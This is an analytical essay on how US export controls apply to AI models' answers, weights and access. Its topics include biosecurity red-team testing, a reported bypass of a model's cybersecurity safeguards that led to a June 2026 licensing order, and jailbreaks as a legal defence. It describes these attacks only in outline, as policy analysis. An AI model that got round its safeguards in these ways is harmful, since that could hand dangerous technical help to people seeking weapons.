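1. The legal definitions depend on what information is for, not on who or what wrote it.
2. A model's answer can contain information that meets those definitions.
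3. The provider decides who can use the model and what safeguards it has.
4. The exporter is whoever controls the transfer, so a provider whose model gives a controlled answer to a foreign person has exported it.

Neither the EAR's definition of "technology" nor the ITAR's definition of "technical data" depends on who wrote the information. A missile schematic is equally useful to an adversary whether it appears in a chat window or a leaked file. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* applies the same reasoning to AI training data, whose classification depends on the information it contains, not the file type.

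Who or what wrote an answer can affect whether an exemption applies, even though it doesn't affect whether the answer meets the definition of controlled technology or technical data. The exemption for fundamental research depends on the researchers' plans to publish, and a model has no such plans. The State Department's theory of compilations depends on the compiler's expertise, and it is unclear whether a model's training would count as expertise.

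The Institute tested whether models produce controlled information. It worked with an ITAR expert who used to analyse whether items belonged on the Munitions List for the State Department. They questioned publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of military item. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and used no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

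The Institute describes the result as a proof of concept. It did not measure how often models give such answers, and nobody built anything to find out whether the answers were right. It has also kept the categories secret to avoid showing people where to look. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the test or tell whether it included Category XIV, which covers biological agents. The testers themselves judged that the answers were controlled, and the State Department did not rule on them.

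The lack of an accuracy check also matters legally. Technical data is information *required* to design or make something, so an answer that looks like a radar design but gives the wrong specifications may fall outside the definition. Any correct parts could still be controlled.

The rest of the argument concerns who the exporter is. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items" abroad. If an engineer emails a drawing overseas, the exporter is the engineer or the engineer's employer. If a user in China gets a controlled answer from an American model, the user is the recipient, so somebody else must be the exporter. The Institute proposes the company that built the model, put it online and gave the user access. That company could have screened its users or blocked the subject, even if imperfectly.

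An AI model supplies much of the content of its answers, unlike drawing software, whose users supply the content of their blueprints. This difference is a reply to the objection that a company selling drawing software also chooses its customers, yet is not thought to export every blueprint they draw. The comparison is closer when a user uploads a document and asks the model to tidy it up, because most of the information then came from the user.

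Jailbreaks are a harder case. A company could argue that a user who tricks its model, like a hacker who breaks into a database, is the one who releases the information. The Institute replies that civil penalties for export violations do not require fault, so being tricked is not automatically a defence. This reply is persuasive for ordinary jailbreaks, because the user is still using the company's service and the company's model writes the answer. In a criminal case, the standard in Roth's case would require prosecutors to prove that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, which would be difficult if it had made a serious effort to block such answers.

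The Institute limits its conclusion to companies that both develop and run a closed model. If a start-up builds a laboratory assistant on another company's model, both companies have some control over who receives the answers, and it is less clear which is the exporter. Open-weight models raise a different problem, because someone who has downloaded one can get an answer on their own computer without anyone sending it.

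Other lawyers are less certain than the Institute that existing law covers outputs. Rozenshtein writes only that the EAR's definition "arguably" covers them. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "unsettled" whether a provider exports anything when it answers a foreign user, though the uncertainty it describes is mostly about access, not particular answers.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment may give model outputs some protection. But Chi Mak's First Amendment defence failed, so the protection is probably weak for answers that contain technical data.

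A lawsuit against the June 2026 order argues that the models are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from sanctions under the 1977 emergency powers statute. The Harvard Law Review essay says their outputs could arguably qualify too. But the EAR no longer depend on that statute, and the essay notes that they contain no such exemption.

### Whether an answer counts as published

Models learn largely from public text and often repeat it, so many of their answers are exempt as published information. The Institute argues that the exemption will sometimes not apply, because the answer may be new, the training data may not have been public in the legal sense, and the answer goes to only one person.

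Novelty is the most important of these. A model can turn scattered facts into a structured method, or extrapolate from them to something no source contains. The Institute quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called such models "a reasoning engine, not a fact database".

Under *Stagg*, an orderly list of published steps is probably exempt, however useful it is. If the model adds something new, only that addition loses the exemption. Such additions are hard to find because an answer usually mixes them with familiar material. It is also hard to prove that an addition is new, since that requires searching everything in print, while a provider can disprove it with one earlier paper.

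The argument about training data is weaker, at least for biology. A model trained on a web page might repeat something that the State Department considers controlled, but most knowledge about pathogens falls under the EAR, which treat information on open websites as published. The source of a fact in the training data also shouldn't matter if the same fact is in a library book, because repeating it is then exempt under either set of rules. Training data causes a real problem only if it includes material that was never public, such as a company's confidential documents. A model could then reveal a trade secret without anyone intending it to.

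The Institute is right that writing to one user is not publication, even if anyone can use the model. But published information remains public when a model repeats it to one user, just as a published paper does when a librarian reads it to a caller. Private delivery therefore matters only if the answer contains something new. In that case, the answer is not published just because the chatbot is open to the public. A provider might reply that anyone could ask the same question, but the next user may get a different answer, and nobody can look up an answer that the model has not yet written.

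Because the EAR exempts the act of publishing, a provider that posted all its answers on an open website might be able to claim the exemption for every one of them, including the dangerous ones. Whether an answer is published is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to give.

The exemption for published information matters less for military items, because a model's help with a Category XIV agent might be a defence service even if every fact in the answer comes from a textbook.

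### Why a provider cannot classify answers as it sends them

According to the Institute, an expert typically needs hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled. A model would have to decide in seconds, for every answer, with less information than an exporter usually has.

| What the decision depends on | How an exporter can find out | What an AI provider usually has |
|---|---|---|
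| The item | The product it sells or the customer's order | Whatever the user mentions |
| The activity | The contract | The wording of the question |
| Whether the information is public | A literature search by a specialist | The model's knowledge, often without a record of where each fact came from |
| The recipient's nationality and location | Identity documents and a delivery address | An email address and an internet address |

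Whether an answer needs a licence can depend on who receives it, as it did for the three people who made request B, but the recipient's details are the hardest to obtain. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that AI companies don't ask for nationality when people sign up, and that users can disguise their location with a commercial VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. An American user can also forward an answer to a foreign colleague after the provider has made its decision.

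Better models would solve part of the classification problem. A model that is good at biology can often identify the organism a protocol is for and search the literature much faster than a lawyer. But it cannot determine a user's citizenship from a biology question. The provider would have to collect proof of identity, which is practical for a vetted group of biologists but much less so for hundreds of millions of casual users.

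The Institute concludes that providers have no good option. They cannot classify answers reliably, and answering everything may break the law. Refusing whole subjects would make the models much less valuable for research and engineering, because the two sets of regulations cover so much of aerospace, manufacturing and other fields. Users could also switch to Chinese models. BIS can relax a control if foreign suppliers offer a comparable item, but it decides one item at a time, and a single model can produce information about many items.

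The Institute wants the government to concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and expect less of providers on other subjects, since no filter will catch everything. This is sensible, but it would be a new policy. Export law does not currently allow a company with good safeguards to release some controlled technology by mistake.

### When safety testers need licences

The same rules can apply inside AI companies. Unreleased models may lack the safeguards that companies add before launch, and many of the employees who use them are foreign nationals. If a model gives one of these foreign nationals a controlled answer, the company may have made a deemed export. The Institute recommends technology control plans that include logs of conversations with internal models.

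The risk is greatest for employees and contractors whose job is to obtain dangerous answers. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how companies test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers ask short factual questions, hold long conversations about weapons and set multi-step tasks, sometimes substituting harmless organisms for dangerous ones. They also record how easily they got past the safeguards. Their prompts, the model's answers and the final report can all contain controlled information.

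Many of the best testers are foreign. Companies work with the British government's AI testing institute and hire outside firms with international staff. If an American tester sends controlled results to a British colleague in California, that is a deemed export. Authorisation can take a month or more, while companies under competitive pressure want to finish testing within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that companies will exclude foreign experts or test less thoroughly.

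How serious this obstacle is depends on which regulations apply. Under the EAR, companies can share some biological technology with nationals of Australia Group countries without a licence, which may be enough for the British colleague. They will usually need a licence to share it with testers from other countries. An exception covers foreign government agencies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefence, but it has strict conditions.

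The ITAR are stricter, because their exemptions for close allies do not cover biological agents. Even an informal discussion of how a model could help someone turn anthrax into a weapon might need the State Department's permission if a British tester is present.

Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named recipients. A company that plans ahead may therefore avoid waiting a month before each test, though this helps little if it wants to bring in a new specialist quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues do not identify any evaluation that licensing stopped or delayed, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

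Testers who intend to publish their results might qualify for the EAR's fundamental research exemption. But they have good reasons to keep the most dangerous answers confidential, and confidential results generally do not qualify. The exemption therefore favours testers who plan to publish everything over those who withhold dangerous results.

The rule on US persons could also affect American testers, even if they never share anything with a foreigner. It covers services that may assist the design of a biological weapon, and a tester might get a model to describe steps towards one. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the rule should not apply, because testing a model to prevent misuse is very different from developing a weapon. That is surely the better reading, since the work is not meant to benefit any weapons programme. But a wilful violation can lead to prison, so a cautious researcher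 may want confirmation from BIS.

Legal uncertainty also makes the risk harder to study. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study how AI might help with weapons could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They often measure how much AI helps with harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Most laboratories would want to use harmless substitutes for safety reasons anyway, so changing the law would close only part of the resulting gap in the evidence.

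Bloomfield and colleagues do not want to abolish the controls. If a developer is responsible when its public model gives controlled information to foreigners, it has a reason to find out beforehand what the model can produce. They propose guidance from BIS and State that would:

- confirm that genuine biosecurity testing serves US national security;
- explain which licences testers should use, including long-term ones;
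- promise faster decisions, with fixed response times; and
- state that testing does not need a licence under the rule on US persons.

They also propose safe harbours, an EAR licence exception and a matching ITAR exemption, that would let approved organisations share test material with foreign specialists without applying each time. The exceptions might cover only people from specified low-risk countries, and organisations might have to screen staff, keep records for officials to inspect and accept regular audits.

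OpenAI had asked for something broader five weeks earlier. In a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 27 October 2025, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked that BIS and State either issue general authorisations for AI safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and in "other sensitive" fields, or confirm that companies need no authorisation. The letter refers to "vetted personnel" but does not specify who would vet them or by what standard.

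The narrower proposal is easier to defend because a company could use a loosely worded authorisation to describe much of its work as safety testing and clear its own staff to see the results. Records and audits would help officials notice abuse. Their cost could burden small testing organisations, so the government might need to match these requirements to the sensitivity of the material.

Developers still lacked clear rules in June 2026. In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress asked the Commerce Secretary what guidance developers could use to judge whether their systems might be restricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked about whole models, not individual answers or safety tests. The order that prompted the letter ran counter to OpenAI's request, since it required a licence even for Anthropic's own foreign employees to use the two models. Commerce withdrew the order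 on 30 June, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

### An AI answer to requests A and B

For request A, a model's faithful summary of published papers on how a listed virus spreads needs no licence, for the same reasons that a person's summary needs none. If the model went beyond the papers and suggested how to make the virus spread more easily, that suggestion would concern development and could be controlled technology if it were correct and unpublished.

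The classification of request B depends on how the model obtained the company's unpublished process for growing a listed bacterium. If an employee uploads the process document and asks for an explanation, the answer mostly contains information the employee already had. Sending that answer abroad may still count as an export, and any improvement the model suggests could be new technology. If the model learned the process from confidential training data, its answer could reveal unpublished production technology to someone who had never seen it, and the provider might need a licence.

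Most likely, the model has never seen the process and pieces together a plausible version from public sources. If this version contains only published steps or general microbiology, it is not controlled. If the model correctly works out an unpublished step that is peculiar to the bacterium, that step could be controlled, even though nobody leaked it. The provider does not have the company's document, so it cannot check whether the model has reproduced the company's method.

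## Controls on model weights and access, and the June 2026 order on two Claude models

Nobody can reliably classify every answer an AI model gives, so a government might prefer to control the model itself. The United States has tried this twice. In January 2025 it put the weights of the most advanced models on the control list, but it never enforced the control. In June 2026 it required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, and it withdrew the requirement after 18 days.

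### The 2025 control on weights

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule mainly concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also created an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and excluded any model whose weights were public. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that most open AI development therefore remained outside the controls.

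A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, much like the 20-litre threshold for fermenters, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. A smaller model trained mainly on biological data could fall far below the threshold of 10^26 training operations and still be more useful to a weapon maker than a large general one.

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. It formally did so 18 months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication on 19 November 2026. BIS also confirmed there that it had never enforced the earlier rule. Lawyers who wrote in June 2026 that the earlier rule was already gone were therefore right in practice, although its text was still in the regulations.

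### Why open weights are outside the EAR

Entry 4E091 excluded weights that anyone may download and pass on, but these would have been exempt anyway because they count as published. Publishing is also exempt, so a developer that needs a licence to send its weights to one foreign partner could avoid the requirement by posting them publicly.

Like the gun files that BIS still controls after publication, model weights take little skill to use. A person who downloads a model needs suitable computers and some technical ability, but does not have to understand how the model works. BIS could therefore make a similar exception and control published weights. This might deter American developers from posting new models, but it could not recall copies already downloaded and would do little about models first published in China.

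In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work if they are applied only at the right "chokepoints". One candidate is the period before publication, when the developer still has the only copy. Another is the supply of advanced chips, which developers need in large numbers to train a leading model. Chip controls do much less to limit the use of existing models, because answering a few questions about a bacterium takes very little computing power.

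*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that American and Chinese officials had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models, and that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on them.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

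The government's stated worry was cyberattacks, not biology. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any foreign person anywhere. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report that quotes the letter. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

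Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers that evening because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The restriction on foreigners therefore cut off Americans too. The shutdown also interrupted safety testing by a close ally, the UK, whose AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

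### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the administration's account on X. He wrote that a company trusted by both sides had found the bypass, which he said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and the administration reluctantly imposed the control after Amodei refused.

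Other officials described the order as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). An official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks (Axios, 2026, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Officials did not plan to restrict rival models because they thought none was as capable.

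On the evening of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It said that the company and outside testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and that nobody had found a method that worked broadly. Anthropic warned that a general standard of withdrawing models over one narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

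The two sides agree that the bypass existed but disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic later tested several older and competing models and said that all of them could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but it named the models, so others can check. Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Officials could reply that the result mattered less than the failure of a safeguard on an unusually capable model, since another bypass might release something worse. Anthropic's comparison does not address that argument, although Anthropic says that no developer can yet prevent every bypass.

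They also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. That could fit with the officials' description of hours of talks if all the talks took place shortly before the order, but not with Anthropic ignoring a known threat for a long time.

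### How Commerce lifted the order

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps:

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign person | Licence needed for every foreign person |
| 26 June | No licence needed for named organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | No change |
| 30 June | Requirement lifted | Requirement lifted |

The first step released the model with fewer safeguards and left the safer one under control. This makes sense if officials were mainly concerned with who would receive the models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5, by contrast, was for anyone with an account.

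Commerce also stopped treating nationality as decisive. A Canadian engineer could use Mythos 5 without a licence if her employer was on the list. An employer knows who its staff are and can supervise them, which an AI company cannot do for members of the public. But the arrangement depended on officials' discretion. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

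Letting Anthropic's foreign staff back in also addressed Rozenshtein's concern that a control on the model's weights might exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

On 30 June Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

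Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's biology safeguards involve the same trade-off.

The order was a sharp change of policy. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models, which deliberately avoided licensing. In late June, OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, without a licence being used. Licensing at least comes with a statute and written terms that a court can examine, which an informal request may lack.

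### The legal basis for the order

Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an is-informed letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing the letter or inviting comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent these letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern particular customers, and public restrictions often follow. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it covered every foreign person in the world.

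One of the two main provisions Commerce cited was section 744.22 of the EAR, which restricts exports for military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this choice odd, because the order also covered people from every other country and Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use. In their letter seeking guidance for developers, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress also asked what the factual basis for that finding was and whether other public models had the same capability.

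Commerce's best answer is probably the risk of diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a customer in Canada, and a provider that cannot check nationality may not notice. Lutnick mentioned "diversion risks" in his second letter. But the same argument would justify worldwide licensing for almost any powerful online service, so Commerce needs to support it with evidence about the particular model.

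The other provision was 50 U.S.C. 4817, part of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the section's process of consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and if not, why it could skip those steps. Interim controls are meant to be fast, because a dangerous model could do harm while officials collected comments. But a control with no expiry date could become permanent without review, and Lutnick's first letter applied "until further notice".

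Section 744.4 would be a more suitable provision for a model that helped people make biological weapons. It covers those weapons in every country, so a worldwide order would fit its scope. Commerce would still need to explain why the risk of such use was unacceptable, and it would face the same dispute about whether a user of an online model receives an export.

### Whether a query is a release

For users inside the United States, the order depended on the deemed-export rule, so Commerce had to treat access as a release. Anthropic's employees may work directly with the weights, and giving them that access is probably a release. Ordinary users see only the model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, if showing them those answers does not release the model, Commerce had no authority to restrict their access.

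The essay expects Commerce to base its argument on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. If a rival can copy much of a model by questioning it, the claim that access gives away the technology has some merit.

The essay replies with a comparison to object code, which BIS excludes from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer it into something like the source code. Something therefore doesn't count as a release just because it could be copied with a lot of work.

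This reply is strong for users inside the country but weaker for users abroad, because sending object code overseas is still an export. Commerce would have to show that the model itself leaves the country when someone abroad queries it, even though its weights stay on American servers. The distillation argument also covers very few people. It could support limits on accounts that send millions of questions, but a doctor who asks Fable 5 about one patient is not copying the model.

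Rozenshtein's theory that outputs can be controlled technology avoids the problem of release. But he recognises that a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, a point on which the company and the government disagreed. He also objects that Lutnick did not specify any controlled items that the outputs would help someone develop or use.

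Another possible defence for Anthropic was the exemption for published software, which the essay calls plausible because the models were so widely available. I find this less convincing, because letting customers use Fable 5 did not amount to publishing it. Nobody outside the company's control could freely copy or share the model.

The government might have used sanctions law instead. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so restricting access to the models would be less novel under sanctions law. But the exemption for "informational materials" might protect the models, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Export control law and sanctions law therefore each support part of the June order, but neither clearly supports all of it.

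### The lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, filed a suit challenging the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its development team included Canadians working from Canada, and the company described losing the models as an "existential" harm.

Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

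The case ended without a ruling on whether access is an export. Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. Commerce can therefore still claim the power it used in June, and another company would have to bring a new case to contest it. A short order is particularly hard to test in court because officials can lift it before a judge decides.

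### Remote access after the June order

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein treats the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such access, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The bill also would not determine which models are controlled, so officials would still need a list entry or a letter to do that.

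BIS's November 2026 rule restricts remote access to computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that takes on such a customer after receiving its chips also needs a licence, and those already serving one have 90 days to get permission. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

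The rule avoids the dispute about release because it applies to the chips, which are certainly exports, and sets conditions on their later use. BIS wants to stop companies from using rented computers to train and run models that could help develop more effective weapons of mass destruction, among other things. The rule limits the use of large amounts of computing power, so it does not stop someone in Shanghai from asking an American model how to repair a fermenter.

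China has also proposed controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies (23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine), according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. The 14 include the core technology of large AI models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or central government functions.

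The ministries' stated aims resemble the competitive motive in American law more than the Australia Group's concern with weapons. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times, a state-run newspaper, say the update is meant to protect national security and keep core technologies from leaving the country. The commerce ministry calls it routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The fact that the update covers biomedicine therefore does not mean that China has adopted the Group's approach to dangerous biological knowledge.

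The Chinese draft also treats transferring technology differently from using a service. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt some digital services from its controls on large models, and that a separate requirement to register some transfers in advance took effect on 16 October. Under the draft, a Chinese company might need permission to transfer a model's underlying technology abroad but not to answer a foreign customer's question. Commerce's June order did not make this distinction, and Anthropic had to suspend service to all users.

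## What carries over to sorting AI biology help by type of task

Governments have only briefly controlled access to whole AI models, so the company that runs a model usually decides which biology questions it will answer. Export officials have tried most of the distinctions a company could use: what activity the information is for, how specialised it is, whether it is public, who wants it and why. Some would make good rules for an AI provider, but users could get around others by lying.

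### What Anthropic and OpenAI restrict now

When Anthropic's classifiers block a biology question sent to a Fable model, the question usually goes to the weaker Opus 5, and the user is notified of the change. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the affected subjects. The list mixes activities, such as molecular design, with whole fields, such as virology, which includes everything from altering a virus to counting patients.

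Anthropic's earlier safeguards were narrower and targeted certain tasks related to weapons development, according to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic now fits its safeguards to what each model can do, so a stronger model gets broader blocks. Export controls, by contrast, mostly don't depend on the helper's ability. An unpublished method for growing a listed bacterium is controlled whether a professor or a student explains it.

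Sending a question to a weaker model has a rough precedent in the 1990s, when American companies sold weak encryption abroad and strong encryption at home. Switching models is easier to defend, because the user knows which model answered and a less expert answer about virology doesn't expose anyone's bank details, as weak encryption could.

Anthropic also has a misuse policy for everyone who uses Claude. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, restricts how people use the company's products and does not exclude any industry as such. An earlier version, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, prohibited developing biological weapons, "including modifications to evade detection or medical countermeasures". Those modifications closely match the genetic changes that turn a dual-use organism into a military item under Category XIV. The latest revision drew partly on attempts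 at weapons development that the company had seen in the past year, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

Anthropic combines a list of sensitive subjects with a ban on harmful purposes, as US export law does. Anyone trying to stop misuse of a dual-use technology might arrive at the same combination, so the similarity doesn't show that the company copied the law.

OpenAI reserves some biology help for approved organisations. It acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

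### Development, production and use

A provider could adopt export law's three activities as task types, and restrict help with developing or producing dangerous organisms while answering most other questions about them. A doctor could then get help treating anthrax. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 had a similar effect. Anthropic says the model now answers more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical care, none of which concern making an organism.

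The three activities leave gaps, however, such as obtaining or releasing a pathogen. A provider would have no reason to copy the separate control on disposal, because it would want to encourage safe disposal. Troubleshooting has no separate category. Advice on a failed culture counts as production, just like a complete set of instructions, even though the person asking may already have the instructions and lack only the fix. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* treats help with laboratory troubleshooting as a capability relevant to biological risk, along with writing code to operate laboratory machines. Export law might class writing that code as "use" or not control it at all. A provider would need its own list of tasks, with separate entries for obtaining, altering, producing, processing, releasing and troubleshooting.

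A provider should also avoid copying the American definition of "use", because a chatbot user could easily stay outside it by asking about one of the six elements at a time. The Australia Group's definition joins the elements with "or", which closes this gap but would restrict many innocent repair questions. A provider can take a middle course by answering single questions and looking at what they add up to over a conversation.

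### The "required" test

Export law leaves general skills uncontrolled by restricting only information that is "peculiarly responsible" for a listed item. An AI provider could apply this test by asking whether an answer would be just as useful for work with a harmless organism. If so, the model would give it. Students could then learn sterile technique, and brewers could scale up fermentations, without proving who they are.

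The test fails when a weapon maker lacks general skill. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the laboratory task on which novices with AI did noticeably better was ordinary cell culture, although the difference could have been due to chance. Users can also get around the test by asking about a harmless relative of the organism they intend to grow. The answer would pass because it is not peculiar to a listed species, but much of it might still work for one.

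Anthropic errs in the opposite direction. As a precaution, its classifier blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. The company narrowed this margin in August by rewriting the classifier's "constitution", its rules on what to block, and describing benign uses in detail. Those descriptions work like the exclusions in a control list, such as the one that takes vaccines out of entry 1C351.

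How far a provider should rely on the "required" test depends on how capable its model is. If the model explains basic methods no better than a textbook, leaving help with general skills unrestricted adds little risk. A model that can diagnose a problem from a photograph and guide a novice through fixing it gives much more help with the same skills. Even then, blocking all help with general skills would affect nearly every biology student, so the provider should first have evidence that the help makes a large difference to someone with harmful aims.

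### Help with equipment the user already owns

Export law's minimum-information rule lets the seller of approved equipment explain how to run it. An AI model could likewise help lawful owners run their equipment without helping them redesign it. This distinction is sensible because fixing a leaking fermenter makes a laboratory safer, and the manufacturer has probably already supplied a manual.

A seller knows who bought the machine, but a chatbot has only the user's claim to own one. A manufacturer could solve this by running its own support assistant for customers who log in with their purchase records. A general-purpose model cannot check ownership, but a false claim does limited harm, since someone without a fermenter gains little from learning how to repair one.

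The greater risk is that someone who lawfully owns the vessel starts asking how to grow a listed bacterium in it. A provider should treat that as a question about production, as export law does.

### Published information and open research

A rule that let models repeat anything already published would be simple and would protect education. It would also avoid pointless refusals, since a user can find a well-known paper without AI. A provider could have the model cite a public source for each step.

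But the rule would also exempt merely compiling public information, which stays public under *Stagg*, and choosing and combining sources is what distinguishes a good model from a search engine. A better rule would exempt summaries and explanations of published findings but treat assembling a working procedure as a separate task. The provider can apply this rule without checking whether each sentence is new.

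Some scientists want to restrict the information before a model learns it. More than 100 researchers have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). An exemption for everything published would weaken such controls, because it would allow training on any data already posted.

The research exemption transfers less well, because any chatbot user can claim they plan to publish. Like the company process in request B, a model's advice is an input to research rather than a result, so the exemption would not cover it even if the researchers sincerely intended to publish.

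Being a real scientist doesn't guarantee good intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The useful part of the exemption is that it considers the setting in which a scientist works. A scientist who works openly at an institution has colleagues and safety officers who may notice something wrong, and a provider can check whether the institution exists.

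### The user's purpose

The end-use rule is the easiest to adopt. If a user says they want a weapon, the model should stop helping, even with routine questions. Very few innocent people say this seriously, so few legitimate users would lose help. The rule also doesn't require a list of organisms or techniques.

The weakness of judging requests by their purpose is that people can lie about it. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. But a provider can review a user's activity over weeks, which can reveal more about purpose than a single message does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. WDBO, a Florida news station, reports that one case involved a request for help making a virus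 more harmful.

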